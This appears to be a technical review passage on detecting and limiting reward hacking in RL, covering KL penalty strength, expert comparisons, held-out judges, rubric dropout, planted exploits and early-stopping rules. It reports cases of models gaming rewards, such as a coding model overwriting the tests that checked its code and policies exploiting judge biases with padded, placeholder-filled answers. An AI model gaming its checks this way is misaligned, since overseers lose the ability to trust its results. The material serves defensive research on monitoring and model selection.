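Here s is the strength of optimisation, the reciprocal of the KL penalty strength β. When s is close to zero, ε is the ordinary mean squared error under the reference policy, which is what labels on reference behaviour estimate. As s grows, ε approaches the largest squared error on any response the reference could give. Take the earlier exploit that the reference model produces once in a million answers, and suppose the proxy overrates it by 3 and is otherwise correct:

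| Strength s | Near 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.3 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching β | Very large | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Error ε | 0.000009 | 0.008 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 9 |

Experts have to examine what the trained policies do, because the error that matters at β = 0.3 would not show up in a sample of reference answers of any practical size.

With a small budget, the designer should first drop the candidates that fail the free checks, such as those with a smallest certifying correlation close to 1. The rest should cover a range of penalty strengths, because experts will struggle to tell near-identical policies apart. The comparison should also include the reference policy, since every candidate may be worse. For insulin, an expert could look at two glucose traces from the same simulated patient, one from each policy, shown in random order, and pick the healthier one.

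Suppose experts would prefer policy A to policy B in a share p of all such pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary 5% test, the designer needs about

n = (0.98 + 0.84·√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − ½)²

| True win rate of A | 55% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed | 783 | 194 | 47 |

At a win rate of 60%, comparing every pair among nine policies would take 36 × 194, or nearly 7,000 comparisons. Comparing each policy with the reference about 50 times, and then the best two with each other 194 times, would take only 644, but it risks dropping a good policy in the first round.

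Robotics researchers have the same problem, because every trial on a real robot takes staff time. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) describes how others have reduced the number of trials with a sequential test, which ends a comparison as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A sequential test requires a stricter threshold than a test with a fixed sample size, because someone who runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches will declare a winner between two identical policies about 19% of the time.

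The other method combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. The same calculation works with experts and an automatic judge. The judge scores thousands of outputs, experts label a hundred of them, and the designer corrects the judge's average by its average error on those hundred. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the experts', the best such correction reduces the variance of the estimate to about 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of what it would be with the expert labels alone. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 280 expert labels without the judge. The designer must measure the judge's error separately for each policy, because one of them may have learned to produce outputs that the judge overrates.

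The highest measured win rate among several policies also tends to be too high. If ten policies are all as good as the reference and each gets 100 comparisons with it, the luckiest will have a measured win rate of about 58%, even though its true win rate is 50%. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new comparisons. Even then, a few hundred comparisons can miss a rare disaster, just as a small set of labels can miss a rare exploit.

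Expert labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a language model learning to program could cheat by overwriting the test that checked its code. The experimenters counted a response as a hack only if the model overwrote the test and failed to write a correct solution. They used perfectly accurate labels to remove every such response from training, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Responses that overwrote the test and also solved the problem stayed in the training data, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests. Similarly, experts who judge only whether a patient ended up healthy would approve bad methods that worked, so they should also mark methods they would not accept.

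A staged release comes closest to measuring the true reward. The new insulin controller could first propose doses while the old one gives them, then treat a few patients under supervision, and then treat more. None of the experiments described so far used a staged release. The arithmetic is the same as for finding rare exploits with labels, so a stage needs about 300 patients for a 95% chance of revealing a severe event that affects 1% of them. That figure assumes a single attempt. A controller that causes the event in 1% of patients still has a 5% chance of passing a 300-patient stage, so a team that keeps retraining and resubmitting equally dangerous controllers has a better than even chance of getting one through within 14 attempts.

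### Judges that training never uses

Language-model developers often replace the experts with a stronger judge, or with a second reward model not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked a stronger judge's scores through long training runs. The reward came from rubrics, which list criteria for each prompt, such as whether an answer is well organised. A cheap model, GPT-4o mini, marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about twenty times as much, both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

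In the main medical run, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 1,000 difficult health questions that came with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge's score and a stronger judge's score rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

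Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the policy cannot rely on any one criterion. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge gave these scores:

| | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half the criteria | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
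| Science, half the criteria | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method mainly slows the decline after the peak. A developer who trained on the full rubric and kept the best checkpoint would have done better than one who used the new method and kept training. The training judge's scores gave no reason to stop, since the late policies scored 95% or more on the training tasks.

The stronger judge is not the true reward either. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the judge could not make its curve bend downwards while the other rises, but they admit that errors that change with the policy could. To check, they read the answers and found that late in training these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and that every answer to the science questions ran to the length limit. A developer could have noticed these problems without using a judge.

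A more worrying case is a judge whose score keeps rising after the true score has started to fall, because it makes some of the same mistakes as the training judge. Suppose, as a simplification, that after t units of training the true score has changed by 4t − t², which peaks at t = 2 with a gain of 4. The policy also learns to exploit mistakes that both judges make, and this adds c·t to the held-out score. The held-out score then peaks at t = 2 + c/2:

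| Growth of the shared error, c | Held-out score peaks at | True gain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | t = 2 | 4 |
| 2 | t = 3 | 3 |
| 4 | t = 4 | 0 |
| 6 | t = 5 | −5 |

The held-out curve has a clear peak in every row, so a peak does not show that the developer has found the best checkpoint. If the held-out measure shares errors with the reward model used in training, the best checkpoint is probably earlier than the peak. A judge from a different model family, or a reward model trained on different people's preferences, should share fewer errors. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons will share many, as members of an ensemble can.

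A public benchmark on a related task is less closely tied to the training reward, but it also measures the intended task less directly. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to handle requests for which a necessary tool is missing at first. Its benchmark score was highest at step 15, while its score on held-out tasks like those in training was highest at step 35. Each score comes from a single evaluation, so the exact steps are uncertain. In a run with a different model, accuracy on the training task rose from 40% to 80%. The overall benchmark score stayed between 59% and 60% from step 25 to step 45, but the score in a category that training had not targeted fell from 61% to 53% between steps 30 and 45. Benchmarks like this can reveal damage to other skills, but they miss an exploit that works only in the training environment.

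Checking often on the same questions gradually makes the scores less reliable. The rubric study had about 30 checkpoints per run. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of one point, the highest-scoring checkpoint would look about two points better than it really is. Using the same questions at every checkpoint makes the errors less independent, which reduces this overestimate, but a developer who also compares dozens of recipes on those questions will start choosing recipes that suit the judge. It is worth reserving one judge and one set of questions for a single final test.

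### Planted exploits

A designer can also add an exploit on purpose and check which policies use it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds exploits into text-based games so that a program can determine with certainty whether a model used them. Similarly, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), according to Yang and colleagues, the experimenters give the judge known biases and then try to detect when the policy begins to exploit them.

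A designer choosing a penalty strength could plant an exploit of known size in the simulator and find the weakest penalty that stops the agent from using it. For insulin, the exploit might be a faulty sensor reading that the proxy rewards. The result applies only to exploits of about that size and rarity, since a larger proxy gain would need a stronger penalty. It doesn't measure the harm from an exploit nobody thought of. If the designer trains the agent to avoid the planted exploits, they no longer work as a test, because the agent may learn to recognise those particular ones.

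### Stopping after two falls in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic stopping rule based on held-out scores, for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared processors. If the score falls at two evaluations in a row, the program ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another job.

They tested the rule on simulated jobs. Most of these were reinforcement learning runs, of which 60% hacked their reward and 40% were healthy:

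| Rule | Hacking runs stopped | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop at 65% of the planned length | 100% | 64.5% |

The last rule stops every reinforcement learning run, healthy or not, so its false-alarm rate should be 100%. The 64.5% figure makes sense only if the calculation also counts other kinds of fine-tuning job, which that rule never stops. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, the false-alarm rate for two falls in a row would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

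With very noisy evaluations, the rule caught only 70% of hacking runs, and its reported false-alarm rate rose to 14%. The standard setting evaluates a run after every 15% of its planned length, and simulated hacking begins when the run is 55% to 75% complete, so a rule that requires four falls almost never stops a run early. Evaluating after every 5% of the planned length saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with less than 1% when evaluating after every 30%.

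The low false-alarm rate depends heavily on the simulator, whose healthy runs keep improving until the end. Real runs often level off. On a plateau where scores differ only by independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row. The chance that this happens at least once is 52% over six evaluations and more than 99% over 30. Stopping on a plateau does little harm because the best checkpoint is kept, but the developer should not conclude that hacking occurred. A safer rule would also require the score to be at least two standard errors below its best.

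Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs. They also treat the evaluation score as the truth in their simulator, so the experiment cannot test what happens when the evaluation shares the reward model's mistakes. If developers adjust the training recipe and try again after every alarm, they will eventually find a recipe that does not set it off, whether or not the model still hacks the reward.

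### An earlier stop or a stronger penalty

Stopping early and penalising distance both limit how far the policy moves, so a designer can partly substitute one for the other. In the simplest case, the proxy rises by g for each unit of distance θ that the policy moves in some direction. With a penalty of (λ/2)·θ², the penalised proxy is highest at θ = g/λ. Without a penalty, t steps of gradient ascent at learning rate η reach θ = η·t·g. These distances are equal when λ = 1/(ηt), so halving the penalty has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty on language models acted like early stopping.

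Replacing a penalty with early stopping works less well when a small change in a network's weights can take the agent to entirely new states. Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the proxy without a penalty and used the true reward to pick the best iteration of each run. Even this ideal early stopping scored −2,240 in traffic, compared with −2,280 for the reference policy and −1,250 for the best occupancy penalty. On insulin it scored −78,260, slightly worse than the reference. It beat the best penalty only in the pandemic simulator, where it scored −9.18 against −10.24. Without a penalty, the agent may go almost directly from the reference policy to the exploit, leaving no good point at which to stop.

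Chen and colleagues give a small example in which the best stopping point can be written as a formula. Training uses the surrogate score 1 − e^(−θ), but the true score is 1 − e^(−θ) − cθ, because each unit increase in θ does damage c that the surrogate does not measure. The true score peaks at θ = −ln c. With c = 0.15, it reaches 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the surrogate rises from 0.847 to 0.969.

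They then added noise to the scores and stopped each run when its score had not improved for a while. When they watched the true score, they stopped at step 9 on average, with a true score of 0.560. When they watched the surrogate, they stopped at step 19, with a true score of 0.547. Stopping when the surrogate levels off seems nearly free of risk here, but that depends on c, which the designer does not know. The surrogate curve is the same for every c, so the rule would still stop at about step 19 if c were 0.45. By then the true score would have peaked at 0.19 around step 2 and fallen to −0.17, below where it started.

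The choice of strength looks similar when a model selects among finished answers. Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-n, in which the model writes N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(s · proxy reward). At s = 0 every answer is equally likely, and at very large s the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Their upper limit on the loss compared with the best possible policy has one term that shrinks like 1/s, because stronger selection makes better use of the proxy. Another term grows with √ε(s), the error from the earlier table, because stronger selection also favors answers that the proxy overrates. The strongest selection gives the lowest limit if the proxy is perfect, but an intermediate strength can be better if the proxy has errors.

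In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a language-model judge stood in for the true reward. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse as n became large, and softer selection reduced the damage. The theory explains why a best strength can exist but not how to find it, since calculating ε(s) requires the true reward.

### Distance as a budget and as an alarm

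Some developers fix a KL budget and stop when the policy reaches it. The size of a budget is easier to understand by comparison with best-of-n sampling. Picking the best of 4 answers uses at most 0.64 nats, the best of 16 uses at most 1.8, and the best of 64 uses at most 3.2. A budget of 10 nats is comparable to picking the best of about 60,000 answers. A developer can reuse a budget from an earlier project that had a trusted score, provided that the reference policy and reward model are of similar quality, which cannot be determined from the budget itself.

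For agents that take many actions, a budget on action distances has the same weakness as an action penalty, because a tiny change in actions can lead to disaster. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the best policy in such an environment can also be arbitrarily far from the reference, so no budget allows that policy while ruling out the disaster.

Occupancy distance works better as a warning of hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues divided each of their training runs into ten segments and recorded whether the agent was hacking in each one. They measured how well each distance separated hacking segments from the rest. The figures below are the probability that a random hacking segment is further from the reference policy than a random non-hacking one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

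| | Occupancy distance | Action distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy distance was the better predictor on every task, by a wide margin on insulin. However, the segments came from runs at many penalty strengths, including very weak ones, so they included failures that are easy to recognise, such as an agent that parks its car permanently. A designer who has already excluded such failures faces a harder problem than the one tested here.

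An alarm also needs a threshold, which a good ranking does not supply. To find the bottom of the scale, a designer can train a discriminator to separate two batches of rollouts from the reference policy, which should give a distance near zero. A policy that was trained without a penalty and visibly hacks the reward gives a point near the top. The designer still has to guess where to put the threshold between them, because a much better policy may also be far from the reference. The discriminator should be one that was not used in training. When the distance is part of the training objective, the agent learns to lower the old discriminator's scores, possibly by finding states that the discriminator misjudges.

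Laidlaw and colleagues also tried to choose λ from distances alone. They trained policies at a series of penalty strengths and chose the one at which the distance fell most sharply compared with the next weaker penalty. A sudden drop might mark the point where the agent gives up its exploit. The results, in true reward, were:

| | Reference policy | Action penalty | State penalty | State-action penalty |
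|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 4.59 | 6.89 | 6.84 |
| Traffic | −2,280 | −55,100 | −1,340 | −1,250 |
| Insulin | −72,640 | −459,920 | −158,740 | −181,650 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −23.10 | −10.60 | −11.88 |

With occupancy penalties, the rule beat the reference policy on three tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the rule comes close to the best λ. On insulin, however, it chose policies more than twice as bad as the reference, even though the candidates included much better penalties. The traffic figure for states is a median of five runs with a standard deviation of 22,630. One run that hacked completely would explain a spread that large. With action penalties, the rule chose a hacking policy on every task.

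A sharp drop in distance may mean that the agent has switched from a bad exploit to a milder one. The rule takes little effort to apply, so it can be used to narrow the range of λ, but someone should still look at the policies on both sides of the drop.

### Choosing blind in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains agents without a reward, so researchers should also choose its settings without one, but many have used the true reward to choose them. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), object that anyone who had that reward could simply train on it. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and tested several substitutes for the true reward. The algorithms were sensitive to their settings, but a substitute was often enough to find good ones.

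*SynIL* (2026), a method for learning from imperfect demonstrations, still tunes a setting by hand for the highest correlation with the true reward. A practitioner with only the demonstrations could not repeat that step.

Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, found that a substitute reward can fail because its scale changes during training. Their agent learned from one demonstration and was rewarded for reaching states from which it could return to the demonstrator's path in one step. A classifier, trained alongside the agent, identified those states. On three of five simulated bodies, the total reward rose and then fell, but the agent's real performance did not. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the classifier had become more accurate. When they divided the agent's total by the total that the same classifier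 gave the demonstration, the ratio tracked real performance on all five bodies.

The discriminator in ORPO also changes throughout training, so its scores at step 100 and step 1,000 may not be comparable. A designer can apply the same idea by using each version of the discriminator to score one fixed set of reference rollouts and one fixed set of obvious hacks, then comparing the agent's score with those of both sets.

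Even the loss on held-out demonstrations, the most natural substitute when cloning a reference policy, can rank policies backwards. Kim and colleagues compared it with their own score, RACE, on eight simulated robot tasks with 12 checkpoints per run. Both methods used ten successful recordings and never ran the policies they were ranking. The table gives the rank correlation with the checkpoints' real success rates:

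| Source of the recordings | Held-out loss | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Successful policy runs | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| Successful policy runs with added noise | −0.47 | 0.78 |

The loss counts every deviation from the recording, including many that the robot could easily correct. RACE ignores deviations no larger than the usual differences between recorded actions in similar states. It gives larger ones a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores step by step, so an early serious mistake lowers the value of every later step. In a 100-step recording, a single step with a score of 0.2 gives an overall score of 0.27 if it comes at step 10 and 0.91 if it comes at step 90.

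When the recordings were demonstrations, RACE ranked the best checkpoint first only 44% of the time, but in the top five 95% of the time. It is therefore useful for deciding which clones to run in the simulator before choosing one as the reference policy. It is much less suitable for evaluating the policies trained afterwards, because it would lower the score of a controller whose treatment of patients is better than any in the recordings.
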